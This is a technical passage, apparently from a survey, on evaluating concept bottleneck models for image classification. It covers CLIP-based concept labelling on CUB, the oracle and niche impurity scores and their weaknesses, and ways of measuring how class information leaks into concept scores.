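Drawings of coloured shapes are unfamiliar to models trained mostly on photographs, so Elements may exaggerate their errors. But CLIP also has trouble with photographs of birds. *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* (Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used CLIP's similarities as concept scores for all 312 CUB attributes and trained a linear class predictor on them. Task accuracy was 75.8%, but concept accuracy was 24.4%. On AwA2, a dataset of animals with 85 concepts,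 task accuracy was 90.1% and concept accuracy 49.0%.

The 24.4% isn't comparable with concept accuracies from other papers. If a bird has about one attribute from each of CUB's 28 groups, always answering "absent" would be right about 91% of the time, so 24.4% can't be the plain share of correct answers at any sensible threshold.

CLIP tended to assign a bird's main colour to all of its parts. For example, it gave one bird high scores for an orange bill, throat, forehead and wing. As in the boat and water problem, the errors are correlated with something else in the image, because mistakes on "orange bill" tend to occur on birds with orange plumage. A detector trained on such labels would learn to detect orange anywhere on the bird.

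Selvaraj and colleagues used human concept labels to train an extra layer that corrects CLIP's scores, which raised concept accuracy to 63.5% on CUB and 81.1% on AwA2. The method needed only 1.4% of the available concept labels on AwA2, but 30% on CUB, or nine labelled images per species. The training also pushes images of the same class towards similar concept scores and images of different classes towards different ones. This rewards recognising the species, so the gain in concept accuracy doesn't show that the detectors now respond to the right parts of the bird.

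A broader comparison in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* suggests that the best labeller depends on the dataset. It covers CUB, the celebrity photographs of CelebA, and Shapes3d, a set of computer-generated scenes. The third labeller, LLaVA, answers questions about images. In each cell below, the first figure is precision (the share of a labeller's answers that are correct) and the second is recall (the share of true cases it finds), both averaged over "present" and "absent" and over concepts:

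| Labeller | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32%, 30% | 58%, 65% | 53%, 58% |
| Grounding DINO | 18%, 64% | 56%, 54% | 97%, 90% |
| LLaVA | 13%, 13% | 69%, 67% | 92%, 66% |

None of the labellers did well on CelebA, even though it consists of ordinary photographs, so unfamiliar images can't fully explain the poor results. Good results on birds evidently don't carry over to faces.

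The CBMs trained on these labels could classify well while predicting the concepts poorly. On CelebA, where the task was to predict the celebrity's recorded gender, a CBM trained on CLIP's similarities had a task F1 score of 0.99 but a concept AUC of only 0.41. The CBM trained on human labels had an F1 score of 0.95 and a concept AUC of 0.75. On CUB, the CLIP-trained model had a higher task score than the one trained with Grounding DINO (0.68 against 0.60) but a much lower concept AUC (0.25 against 0.79).

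The lowest AUC figures are odd. If they are AUC-ROC, an average of 0.25 is well below chance, so images without the concept usually score higher than images with it, and reversing the scores would produce fairly good detectors. If they are areas under a precision-recall curve, where guessing scores about the concept's base rate, 0.25 on CUB would be close to chance. These readings imply very different things about CLIP, so it's worth checking the direction of the scores before relying on the absolute values.

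Grounding DINO's and LLaVA's high precision on CUB should also be checked. The prompt to LLaVA named the image's class. A model given the species name can answer from its training data about that bird without using the photograph, and its labels then have the same fault as class-level labels. Before trusting surrogate labels, one should check whether the labelling model was given the class or was asked only about concepts already listed for it, and repeat the labelling on a sample without that help.

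## Measuring purity with the oracle and niche impurity scores

A detector can match reliable labels and still carry information about other concepts. Suppose a "yellow crown" score is above 0.9 for every yellow crown but is slightly higher when the beak is long. A person who corrects that score also changes the information about the beak that reaches the class predictor. Purity tests check for this extra information by training a small helper network to predict other concepts from one concept's score.

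### Predicting an unrelated concept

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues ran an informal version of this test on synthetic data in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). They drew three independent random numbers per example and defined three concepts, each present when its number was positive. A CBM received seven nonlinear functions of the numbers and had to predict whether at least two concepts were present. Because the concepts are independent, a pure score for one should predict either of the others with an AUC-ROC of 0.5.

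In a jointly trained CBM, each score predicted its own concept almost perfectly but also predicted the others with an AUC-ROC of 0.63 to 0.67. When the researchers dropped the third concept from the list, the two remaining scores each predicted it at about 0.75. The CBM predicted the class with an AUC-ROC of 0.999, which confirms that the scores contained information about the missing concept. The true values of two concepts alone allow at most 0.875, because the third concept decides the class whenever the first two differ. Adding an unlabelled unit to the bottleneck helped only a little. The labelled scores still predicted the missing concept at 0.68 to 0.69, and the extra unit did not reliably learn it.

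Joint training isn't the only cause. The same researchers sequentially trained a CBM on handwritten digits that included no 4s or 5s, with "is a 4" and "is a 5" as its only concepts. The true labels are "absent" for every image, so they contain no information about whether a digit is odd or even. The class predictor still classified digits as odd or even with 69% accuracy from the two concept scores. A graded score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", so it also reflects other aspects of the digit's shape.

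They also tested concept whitening, which makes the components of a network layer uncorrelated and aligns each concept with one of them. They could still predict each concept from components aligned with other concepts, since uncorrelated components can still depend on each other.

That experiment used the digits 1 to 6, with "is a 1", "is a 2" and "is a 3" as concepts, and it shows where the informal test fails. Because these concepts are mutually exclusive, the true label for "is a 1" predicts "is a 2" with an AUC-ROC of 0.6 if the six digits are equally common. Even a perfect detector would therefore look impure when judged against 0.5. The problem is worse for bird concepts, because a blue forehead usually comes with a blue crown.

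Disentanglement learning, which trains networks to describe data by separate underlying factors, has many metrics for a similar purpose. *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* argues that these metrics don't suit concepts. They penalize any correlation between factors, and they assume each factor is represented by one number, whereas a CEM represents each concept with a vector. Some also require generating new images from chosen factors, which isn't possible with a fixed set of photographs.

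### The purity matrix and the oracle impurity score

The paper's solution is to compare each score with the true label of its own concept. For $k$ concepts, let $\hat{c}_i$ be the model's representation of concept $i$, either a number or a vector, and let $c_j$ be the true label of concept $j$. The purity matrix $\pi(\hat{c}, c)$ has $k$ rows and $k$ columns:

$$\pi(\hat{c}, c)_{ij} = \text{the AUC-ROC of a helper network that predicts } c_j \text{ from } \hat{c}_i.$$

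The diagonal entries show how well each representation predicts its own concept, and the other entries show how well it predicts the rest. Repeating the procedure with true labels as inputs gives the oracle matrix $\pi(c, c)$, which contains the predictability that comes from real correlations. The oracle impurity score (OIS) measures the distance between the two matrices:

$$\text{OIS} = \frac{2}{k}\,\lVert \pi(\hat{c}, c) - \pi(c, c) \rVert_F,$$

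where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This is twice the root-mean-square difference between corresponding entries. The factor of 2 makes the maximum 1, since an AUC-ROC between 0.5 and 1 can differ from another by at most 0.5.

Take two independent concepts, "yellow crown" and "long beak", with these matrices:

$$\pi(c,c) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \pi(\hat{c},c) = \begin{pmatrix} 0.98 & 0.80 \\ 0.55 & 0.97 \end{pmatrix}.$$

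The differences are −0.02, 0.30, 0.05 and −0.03. Their squares add up to 0.0938, whose square root is 0.306, and the factor $2/k$ is 1, so the OIS is about 0.31. Nearly all of it comes from the top right entry, where the crown score predicts long beaks at 0.80 although knowing the true crown colour would not help.

Squaring removes the sign of each difference, so a score also counts as impure if it predicts another concept worse than the true label does, or if it predicts its own concept badly.

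### The niche impurity score

Information about a concept can also be spread over several scores, none of which predicts it well alone. The niche impurity score (NIS) looks for this by setting aside the scores most closely related to a concept and trying to predict the concept from the rest:

1. For every score $i$ and label $j$, compute the absolute Pearson correlation between them, $\nu(i,j)$. If the representation is a vector, use the largest correlation among its entries.
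2. Choose a threshold $\beta$ between 0 and 1. The niche of concept $j$ is the set of scores with $\nu(i,j) > \beta$.
3. Predict label $j$ from the scores outside the niche, and record the AUC-ROC as the niche impurity $\text{NI}_j(\beta)$.
4. Average over the concepts, and repeat for thresholds of 0, 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 1.
5. Take the area under the resulting curve:

$$\text{NIS} = \int_0^1 \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \text{NI}_j(\beta)\, d\beta.$$

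A NIS of about 0.5 is meant to show that the scores outside the niches predict nothing, and 1 that they predict everything.

Step 3 of the published definition is loosely worded. The classifier receives the scores outside the niche, but the paper then describes those same scores as masked. The rest of the text only makes sense if the scores inside the niche are masked, and the paper's results support that reading. For a set of pure scores described below, the paper reports a NIS of 66%, while masking the scores inside the niche gives about 63% and masking those outside gives about 99%.

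Another ambiguity, which matters more to anyone implementing the score, is whether to train one classifier or a new one for each niche. The definition uses a single classifier, which suggests training it once on all the scores and masking some of them at test time. But that classifier may have learned to rely on a concept's own score and neglect the others. Training a new classifier for each niche would recover more of the information in the remaining scores, but it would take more compute.

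### Scores made impure on purpose

To check that the measures work, the researchers constructed two sets of scores for five correlated concepts. The pure scores were random numbers between 0.95 and 1 when the concept was present and between 0 and 0.05 when it was absent. The impure scores had the same ranges, but the researchers divided each range into 16 slots, one for each combination of the other four concepts. The exact value of an impure score therefore encoded the presence or absence of all five concepts, yet both sets had perfect accuracy at any ordinary threshold.

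| Measure | Pure scores | Impure scores |
|---|---|---|
| OIS (lower is better) | 4.7% | 22.6% |
| NIS (lower is better) | 66.3% | 72.4% |
| SAP (higher is better) | 48.7% | 48.8% |
| Mutual information gap (higher is better) | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| $R^4$ (higher is better) | 99.95% | 99.95% |
| DCI disentanglement (higher is better) | 99.99% | 99.50% |

The last four are disentanglement metrics, and they barely changed. For the mutual information gap, this is because the researchers estimated it with a histogram of 20 bins, each about 0.05 wide, so all the hidden detail fell within one bin. A finer histogram might have revealed it.

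OIS rose almost fivefold but also missed most of the hidden information. The concepts had underlying correlations of 0.25, which gives off-diagonal oracle entries of about 0.58. A helper network that decoded the slots perfectly would raise all 20 entries to 1, for an OIS of about 75%. The reported 22.6% corresponds to entries of roughly 0.71. The helper network had 32 hidden units and trained for 25 epochs, and evidently couldn't separate 16 slots within a range of 0.05. A low OIS therefore means a small network found little extra information, and a class predictor with more capacity or training might find more.

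NIS was already 66% for scores that were pure by construction, and it rose by only six points. Unlike OIS, NIS does not subtract an oracle baseline, so real correlations between the concepts raise it.

### Experiments with trained models

The same paper applied both scores to trained models, mostly on dSprites, a set of 64-by-64-pixel images of squares, ellipses and hearts. The five concepts described the object's shape, size, rotation and position, and together they determined which of eight classes an image belonged to. The researchers trained one CBM on the original images and another on a version in which 75% of the training images had a background shade specific to their class.

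On clean test images, the two models predicted the concepts about equally well, but the model trained with shaded backgrounds was much worse at predicting the class. Its OIS and NIS were higher. The researchers suspect that its concept scores also encoded the background. OIS can detect this because the background predicts the class, which in turn predicts other labelled concepts. A background cue unrelated to every concept on the list would not change OIS.

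#### Correcting scores that are not probabilities

Some CBMs pass the class predictor a logit, the network's raw output before it is converted to a probability between 0 and 1. Logits have no fixed range, so they can carry more extra information. Two CBMs on dSprites, one with logits and one with probabilities, had similar concept and task accuracy. When the researchers corrected randomly chosen concepts, task accuracy rose in the model with probabilities and fell in the model with logits, which also had the higher OIS and NIS.

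However, the corrections differed between probabilities and logits. A corrected probability became 0 or 1, while a corrected logit became the 5th or 95th percentile of that concept's logits. To remove this difference, the researchers compared two logit models with class predictors of different sizes. Corrections helped the model with the larger class predictor and harmed the other, which again had the higher OIS and NIS. Both comparisons are consistent with the idea that impurity makes corrections unsafe, but two pairs of models are too few to show how reliably the scores predict whether corrections will be unsafe.

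In a related experiment on the three-number data, shrinking the concept part of a CBM raised its OIS and lowered its concept accuracy. Some of the rise must come from the lower accuracy, since OIS counts a weak prediction of a concept's own label as impurity.

#### Comparing families of models

The researchers also compared CBMs with concept whitening, with two methods that discover concepts using only class labels, and with variational autoencoders, which learn to compress and reconstruct images. For models trained without concept labels, the researchers also had to match each concept to the learned component that best predicted it.

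CBMs had the lowest OIS and NIS. Concept whitening also trains on concept labels, but its OIS was at least as high as that of methods that don't. Among the autoencoders, versions trained on pairs of images that shared some property had a higher OIS but a lower NIS than versions with no supervision. According to the paper, their NIS was lower because their representations predicted the concepts less well overall. A model can therefore have a low NIS because it learned less, rather than because it kept its concepts apart.

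These 2023 results come from small networks and generated images, and later papers have applied the impurity scores to photographs and medical scans. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) measured OIS for six kinds of CBM on CUB. With all 112 concepts, OIS ranged from 3.8% to 8.7% and was highest for a CEM trained to respond well to corrections. Removing a random half of the concepts raised the range to 12–18%, which fits the earlier finding that concept scores take on information about missing concepts. A training penalty on how much information the concept scores retain about the image lowered the CEM's OIS from 8.7% to about 6.1%.

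For the standard jointly trained CBM, Galliamov and colleagues report an OIS of 4.69 ± 0.43% and a NIS of 66.25 ± 2.31%. These figures, including the error margins, are identical to those in the 2023 paper for the artificial pure scores. Two different datasets are very unlikely to produce that match by chance, so this row of the results needs checking before anyone relies on it.

### What a high or low OIS can hide

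An OIS can be high because the detectors are poor. In *Certified, Not Explained*, Parveen and Zia (2026) trained CBMs to judge lung nodules on CT scans from six concepts that radiologists rate, such as how spiky the edge is. All five models had an OIS between 0.335 and 0.349, well above the 0.226 of the deliberately impure scores. But 54% to 60% of the squared OIS came from the diagonal, so more than half of the measured impurity came from detectors failing to predict their own concepts.

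They propose reporting the two parts separately. Let $\overline{\text{diag}}$ and $\overline{\text{off}}$ be the averages of the diagonal and off-diagonal entries, with a superscript $o$ for the oracle matrix. Then

$$\text{EXCESS} = \overline{\text{off}} - \overline{\text{off}}^{\,o}, \qquad \text{NEX} = \frac{\overline{\text{off}} - 0.5}{\overline{\text{diag}} - 0.5} - \frac{\overline{\text{off}}^{\,o} - 0.5}{\overline{\text{diag}}^{\,o} - 0.5}.$$

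EXCESS measures how much more information, on average, a concept's representation carries about other concepts than the true labels do. NEX makes the same comparison relative to how well each representation predicts its own concept. In one test, giving each concept its own group of features lowered EXCESS by 0.024 in AUC-ROC, consistently across all five data folds, while OIS hardly changed (0.349 against 0.347).

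Their final model shows why the separate figures are useful. Its EXCESS was 0.005, so on average its representations carried no more information about other concepts than the true labels would. But the average off-diagonal entry was about 0.685 and the average diagonal entry 0.694, so the features for one concept predicted the other five almost as well as their own. NEX, at about 0.60, reflects this. Positive and negative differences can also cancel in EXCESS. The share of OIS that came from off-diagonal entries implies a typical difference of about 0.12 in either direction, so some pairs of concepts may have leaked noticeably.

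A low OIS can hide a detector that responds to the wrong concept if the two concepts usually occur together. Suppose the "blue crown" score is an exact copy of the "blue forehead" label, and each concept is present in half of the images. If the concepts were independent, the OIS would be 0.71. If their labels agree in 95% of images, the crown score predicts blue crowns with an AUC of 0.95 and blue foreheads with an AUC of 1, while the true crown label would get 1 and 0.95. The OIS is then only 0.07, although the detector is equally wrong in both cases. Subtracting the oracle's values removes the effect of real correlations between concepts, but here it also removes most of the evidence that the detector relies on a proxy.

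The OIS also depends on the number of concepts. In the two-concept example, a single excess of 0.30 produced almost all of the OIS of 0.31. The same excess in one entry of a matrix for 112 concepts would add about half a percentage point. A few badly contaminated detectors can therefore go unnoticed when the OIS on CUB is 4%. OIS and NIS only compare scores with labels, so neither can detect a score that depends on the wrong region but reveals nothing about other concepts.

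### Objections to both scores

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) argue in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* that OIS fails on a case with a known answer. In what they call a hard CBM, the class predictor receives only yes-or-no concept predictions and is trained separately from the concept detectors, so the predictions can't carry extra detail. They argue that OIS should therefore be near zero, but they found it was well above zero on every dataset they tried, and similar to its values for models that leaked heavily.

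A hard CBM can correctly receive a non-zero OIS, because a hard detector can be inaccurate or can predict "blue crown" whenever it detects a blue forehead, and OIS is designed to count both. Sampling error is a more serious problem. The published procedure trains the helper networks on 80% of the test images and computes the AUC-ROC on the remaining 20%. For the three-number data, that leaves 200 examples, on which the AUC-ROC of a predictor no better than chance has a standard error of about 0.04. If the errors in the two matrices are independent, they alone produce an OIS of about 9%, because squaring makes errors in either direction count as impurity.

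Repeated evaluations of the same model also gave very different values, since each one trains new helper networks. Parisini and colleagues compared pairs of CBMs with nearly identical accuracy. In one pair, replacing every concept score with its true value left one model's class predictions intact but lowered the other's task accuracy by 67 percentage points. OIS was too uncertain to distinguish the models in such pairs. Over many models, OIS correlated significantly with this loss of accuracy on only three of eight datasets. The correlation was 0.44 on CUB and −0.06 on a set of skin lesion images. Their own score, based on the information each concept carries about the class, correlated with the loss on all eight datasets.

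#### When the niche score moves the wrong way

Their objection to NIS is more serious. They found that NIS was high for hard CBMs and tended to be lower for models that leaked more. Some simple cases show that the definition of NIS allows both kinds of error.

Suppose the concepts are independent and each score depends only on its own concept. If a score has a correlation of $r$ with its label, it belongs to the niche for thresholds below $r$, where the other scores predict nothing and the niche impurity is 0.5. Once the threshold passes $r$, the score drops out of its own niche, and the classifier can use it to predict its own concept. If it does so with an AUC-ROC of $A$, then

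$$\text{NIS} = 0.5\,r + (1-r)\,A.$$

A perfect yes-or-no score has $r = 1$ and a NIS of 0.5. A pure score with a weaker correlation has a higher NIS, even though it contains no information about any other concept. The table gives the values expected with unlimited data for two independent, equally common concepts.

| Scores for "yellow crown" and "long beak" | OIS | NIS |
|---|---|---|
| Both perfect, 0 or 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
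| Both pure, 0 if absent; if present, 0.1 in 90% of images and 1 in the rest | 0 | 0.78 |
| Both pure but noisy, with $r = 0.53$ and $A = 0.81$ | 0.27 | 0.65 |
| Both are copies of the "long beak" label | 0.71 | 0.50 |

The detectors in the second row are perfect, since they score every image with the concept above every image without it. Their scores have a correlation of only 0.45 with the labels because most of the positive scores are close to 0, and NIS counts this weak correlation as impurity. A pure score that correlates weakly with the labels therefore inflates NIS, most of all when it ranks images well. If the score is only noise, NIS returns to 0.5.

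In the last row, NIS makes the opposite error and takes its best possible value, even though the crown detector has nothing to do with crowns. Both scores belong to the niche for "long beak", so NIS leaves them out when it tests that concept, and neither can predict "yellow crown". In general, a leak raises NIS only while it is too weak to bring the leaking score into the other concept's niche. With normally distributed noise, a crown score that has a correlation of 0.53 with the beak label gives "long beak" a niche impurity of about 0.65, averaged over thresholds. A stronger leak, with a correlation of 0.89, gives 0.55.

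These effects can explain why NIS falls as leakage grows, but they don't fully explain its high values for hard CBMs. A hard detector that is right 99% of the time on independent, equally common concepts should have a NIS of about 0.51. Correlated concepts would raise this, as they did for the artificial pure scores, but Parisini and colleagues found high values on every dataset. The cause could be less accurate detectors or the way the code trains and masks its classifier. Until the cause is known, NIS is a poor basis for choosing between models.

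A version of the niche impurity score with fewer problems would always leave out the concept's own score, predict the concept from all the other scores, and subtract the result of predicting it from the other concepts' true labels. This version would still aim to find information spread over several scores, but it wouldn't depend on a correlation threshold. On CUB's class-level labels it would still detect little, because the other 111 true labels already predict almost any concept.

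### Comparison with measures of how concepts relate

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024), in *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*, examine relations between concepts without helper networks. They represent each concept by a single vector, such as its CAV or its average CEM embedding, and find its $t$ nearest neighbours among the other concepts. The similarity between two sets of vectors is the average share of neighbours they have in common:

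$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{|N(v_i) \cap N'(v_i)|}{t}.$$

Four measures follow from this. Stability is the similarity between training runs with different random seeds, and robustness is the similarity after small changes to the images and labels. Responsiveness is whether the neighbours change, as they should, when the data become mostly noise. Faithfulness is how closely the neighbours match those expected from each concept's effect on the class.

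On CUB, with three neighbours per concept, stability was 0.03 for CEMs and 0.01 for CAVs. Picking three of the other 111 concepts at random would give about 0.03, so the neighbours were no more repeatable than chance. The CEM result is less alarming than it looks, because CEM training doesn't require the vectors for different concepts to be comparable, and a class predictor can use them even if they aren't. OIS doesn't depend on the vectors being comparable, because a helper network can learn to read any arrangement of them.

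Raman and colleagues report that higher robustness went with lower OIS on most of their datasets. But they compared only CEM embeddings and the true labels, which have an OIS of zero apart from sampling error because they are the oracle. The result therefore shows that labels usually have more robust neighbours than CEMs do. dSprites was an exception, with a robustness of 0.19 for the labels and 0.24 for the CEM. We still don't know whether robustness and OIS would rank two trained models in the same order.

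One of their datasets, handwritten digits in which each digit has its own colour, shows the limits of the oracle. The true label for "2" predicts the colour of the 2s perfectly, so a "2" detector that responds only to colour has an OIS of zero.

### Running the test

The helper network should be large enough to find the information the class predictor could use. On dSprites, OIS was stable once the network had at least 32 hidden units, and NIS once it had at least 16 per layer. But a network of the recommended size found only a fraction of the information hidden in the artificial impure scores. Converting probabilities to logits first would help because it spreads out values crowded near 0 and 1. If a network with several times as many units gives a noticeably higher OIS, the smaller network's result was too low.

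The number of positive test images limits how precise each entry can be. CUB's test set has 5,794 images, so holding out 20% gives about 1,159, and a concept with a base rate of 5% is present in about 58 of them. The AUC-ROC for predicting that concept then has a standard error of up to about 0.04. Cross-validation makes better use of the data by holding out each image in turn. The proportion of images with each concept should be the same in every split.

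A full run on CUB trains 12,544 helper networks for the model and as many again for the oracle, although the oracle matrix needs computing only once for each split. Repeating the evaluation with new helper networks is useful for measuring the noise in the test, but it doesn't measure how much models trained in the same way vary. Measuring that requires retraining the model with several seeds.

A control with the same accuracy would show how much of an OIS comes from ordinary mistakes. The control is a copy of each concept's true labels, with some flipped at random to give as many false negatives and false positives as the detector has. These copies contain no information about other concepts beyond the real correlations. If their OIS is 12% and the model's is 13%, the model's score is little evidence of impurity.

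The single score should come with the matrix of signed differences. A row with many positive off-diagonal entries suggests that a detector carries too much information about other concepts, and a column with many suggests that information about one concept has spread into other concepts' scores. For a particular concept, the most useful results to report are its own AUC-ROC, its largest excess over the oracle, and which other concept that excess involves. The oracle entry for that pair should also be included, because when it is close to 1, the test could not have distinguished the two concepts.

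## Measuring class information carried by concept scores

OIS and NIS test whether a concept's score contains information about other concepts. A score can also contain class information that none of the labelled concepts express. This is worth checking on CUB, because the workers' labels identify only 37.5% of test birds, while CBMs and CEMs commonly classify more than 70% correctly.

The extra information can reach the class predictor in two ways. It can bypass the concept scores, as in a concept embedding model (CEM), where the predictor receives a vector for each concept but the user sees only a probability. The scores can also encode the class themselves, either through small differences in their values or because the concept detectors respond to the species.

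### Soft and hard scores

Early work on leakage compared soft scores, which are probabilities, with hard scores, which are 0 or 1. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), describe a classifier for cats and dogs whose only concepts are "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so the true concept labels can't separate them. But the detectors might score "fur" slightly higher than "tail" for cats and slightly lower for dogs. A class predictor trained on these scores can tell the animals apart by checking which score is larger. Rounding both scores to 1 removes the difference.

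*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested concept bottleneck models (CBMs) on synthetic data whose concept labels carried no information about the class. A CBM still classified accurately with soft scores, but its accuracy fell to about 50% with hard scores.

Soft scores cause this problem only if the class predictor learns to use them. In a comparison on CUB by Galliamov and colleagues, jointly trained CBMs reached a task accuracy of 70.8% with soft scores and 65.0% with hard ones. With independent training, where the class predictor learns from the true concept labels, task accuracy was 63.9% with soft scores and 64.4% with hard ones. Concept accuracy was 95.6% in all four cases, so it did not reflect the differences in task accuracy.

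Havasi and colleagues used a stricter measure, the share of images for which all 112 concept predictions are correct. A soft joint model with little weight on the concept labels predicted every concept correctly for 0.1% of CUB images and the species correctly for 82.1%. For a hard CBM, the figures were 68.0% and 79.5%. They also built a hard model that predicts the concepts one at a time, using its earlier predictions as well as the image. This model predicted every concept correctly for 81.4% of images and the species correctly for 81.7%.

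They present this as a way to get high accuracy without leakage. But on class-level labels, getting all 112 concepts right means reproducing the species' entire profile. A model that recognised the species in 81% of images and then output that species' profile would produce almost the same pair of figures. Hard scores remove the small differences that soft scores can carry, but as Saralajew and colleagues point out, 112 yes-or-no answers can still identify the species.

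### Probing the scores

In their audit, Saralajew's team measured both routes with probes, which here are linear classifiers that predict the species from a trained model's outputs. The procedure is:

1. Train the CBM or CEM, freeze it, and record its task accuracy, $A_{\text{native}}$.
2. Fit a probe to its continuous concept scores and record the accuracy, $A_{\text{cont}}$.
3. Round the scores to yes or no, fit a second probe, and record $A_{\text{disc}}$.
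4. For a CEM, fit a third probe to the internal concept vectors and record $A_{\text{emb}}$.

Three gaps follow:

$$\Delta_{\text{bypass}} = A_{\text{native}} - A_{\text{cont}}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{enc}} = A_{\text{cont}} - A_{\text{disc}}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{emb}} = A_{\text{emb}} - A_{\text{cont}}.$$

The bypass gap is the accuracy that the probe can't reproduce from the scores. The encoding gap is the accuracy lost by rounding the scores, and the embedding gap is the accuracy gained by reading the internal vectors instead. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information that soft scores add about the class once the hard scores are known, which roughly corresponds to the encoding gap.

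The models used a ResNet18 network, and each result is an average over three training runs:

| Model and labels | Native | Continuous scores | Rounded scores | Internal vectors | Bypass gap | Encoding gap | Embedding gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM, class-level | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% | 75.0% | 7.2 | 0.1 | 5.3 |
| CBM, class-level | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% | – | 3.6 | 0.6 | – |
| CEM, instance-level | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% | 68.6% | 15.3 | 13.5 | 16.3 |
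| CBM, instance-level | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% | – | 1.0 | 5.1 | – |

The CEM's scores do not account for all of its accuracy, especially with instance-level labels, and its internal vectors contain most or all of the missing information. In another check, the team rounded the scores of a CEM trained on class-level labels and found the species whose profile differed from them in the fewest concepts. This species matched the CEM's prediction for 79.5% of images. For the other 20.5%, a user would see concepts that best matched a different species from the one the model predicted.

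#### How far to trust the gaps

Low probe accuracy could mean that the probe is too weak to extract the information. The probe on the internal vectors helps check for this. It used the same linear method, came within two points of the CEM's native accuracy on class-level labels, and slightly exceeded it on instance-level labels. Linear probes can therefore recover the class when it is encoded linearly. The scores might still encode it nonlinearly, so fitting a small neural network to the same scores would be a useful second check.

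The CBM's bypass gap also shows how precise the method is. A plain CBM has no route around its scores, so its gap of 3.6 points must come from a difference between the probe and the model's own class predictor. Saralajew and colleagues suggest that the gap may arise because the class predictor was trained jointly with the rest of the network, while the probe was fitted afterwards. In another of their models, rounding the scores raised the probe's accuracy by 3.2 points, although rounding can't add information. Gaps of three or four points are therefore weak evidence of a bypass. The CEM's gap of 15.3 points is well beyond this range, but its gap of 7.2 is less clear-cut.

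A small drop in accuracy after rounding can also be misleading. With class-level labels, rounding lowered the CBM's accuracy by only 0.6 points, because its yes-or-no answers alone were enough to identify the species in 68.5% of images. With instance-level labels, the figure was 52.1%, well above the 37.5% for the workers' own labels. That difference could come from species cues or from detectors making fewer random mistakes than the workers.

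The bypass gap doesn't measure whether the concepts have the right names. Tapli and colleagues point out that many CBMs built on vision-language models compute their scores as $W_c\,e(x)$, where $e(x)$ is the image's embedding, and then classify with another linear layer $W_f$. The two steps amount to a single linear classifier, $W_f W_c\,e(x)$, which can classify well even when the concepts are random strings. The class predictor in such a model uses only the scores, so there is no bypass.

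### What puts class information into the scores

Saralajew's team varied the design choices within one type of model to find out which ones let class information into the concept scores. For each concept, the model computes the cosine similarity between a learned concept vector and every location in the image, and takes the highest value as the score. After training, a linear probe predicts the species from the frozen scores, so no version of the model can bypass them.

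The most important choice was the receptive field, the area of the image that can affect the features at one location. In a ResNet50 it covers most or all of the image. The team replaced this network with BagNets, which restrict each location to a small square patch. The largest patch was 33 pixels wide, or about 2% of the area of a 224-by-224 image. All of these models used class-level labels:

| Receptive field | Trained to predict | Concept accuracy | Concept AUC-ROC | Species accuracy from scores |
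|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | Concepts | 95.8% | 92.9% | 72.1% |
| 33 pixels | Concepts | 90.4% | 83.2% | 42.8% |
| 17 pixels | Concepts | 84.0% | 80.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 pixels | Concepts | 76.2% | 74.0% | 15.9% |
| 33 pixels | Concepts and species | 70.6% | 72.4% | 55.0% |

Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the class information in the ResNet50's scores comes from outside the local patch. They also note that the 42.8% is close to the 37.5% from the workers' labels, so the restricted scores contain about as much class information as those labels.

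The first four rows have another possible explanation. Class-level labels identify the species almost perfectly, so any change that makes the detectors worse at predicting those labels also removes class information. Small patches make the detectors worse, partly because a wing pattern or the shape of a bill may not fit into nine pixels. The fall from 72% to 16% therefore combines the loss of species cues with the loss of evidence for the concepts themselves, and the table doesn't show how much each contributes.

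The last row is harder to explain this way. Adding the species to the training objective raised the accuracy of species predictions made from the scores from 43% to 55%, while concept accuracy fell from 90% to 71%. A detector that always predicts "absent" would get 75% or more. This is the clearest evidence in the experiment that joint training changes what the scores represent.

The experiment has other confounds. Replacing a ResNet50 with a BagNet changes more than the receptive field, and the team did not test every combination of choices. For example, they used joint training only with 33-pixel patches. The models in this experiment also received images cropped around the bird, while the CBM and CEM in the probe experiment did not, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

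Two other suspected sources of class information have less support. The team expected that computing all concepts from one shared vector would let class information spread between them, but sharing reduced how accurately species could be predicted from the ResNet50's concept scores, from 72.1% to 64.7%. They attribute this to cosine scoring, since one vector can't point in the direction of several concepts at once.

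The other possible source of class information was the length of the feature vector, which can raise many scores together. When the team fixed the lengths of the feature and concept vectors in a standard CBM, task accuracy fell from 39.8% to 3.4%, while concept accuracy barely changed. They take this as evidence that length carries class information. But fixing the lengths also confines the scores to a narrow range, which may have made the class predictor harder to train. The ResNet50 with a shared vector also had fixed lengths, and a probe still recovered the species from its scores 64.7% of the time.

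### Measuring leakage in bits

Probes measure the class information in all the scores together. Parisini and colleagues proposed scores that measure leakage for individual concepts, using mutual information. The mutual information $I(A;B)$ is the average number of bits that knowing $A$ provides about $B$. Let $C_i$ be the true label for concept $i$, $\hat{C}_i$ the model's representation of it, and $Y$ the class. Apart from any scaling, the two kinds of leakage are the differences

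$$\underbrace{I(\hat{C}_i;Y) - I(C_i;Y)}_{\text{concept-task leakage}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \underbrace{I(\hat{C}_i;C_j) - I(C_i;C_j)}_{\text{interconcept leakage}}.$$

In the example of cats and dogs, the true label for "fur" is always "present", so it provides no information about the class. If the animals were equally common and the "fur" score were always 0.97 for cats and 0.95 for dogs, the score would provide one bit. Its concept-task leakage would therefore be one bit, even though the rounded score would always match the true label. Interconcept leakage applies the same idea to information about other concepts, much as OIS does using AUC-ROC.

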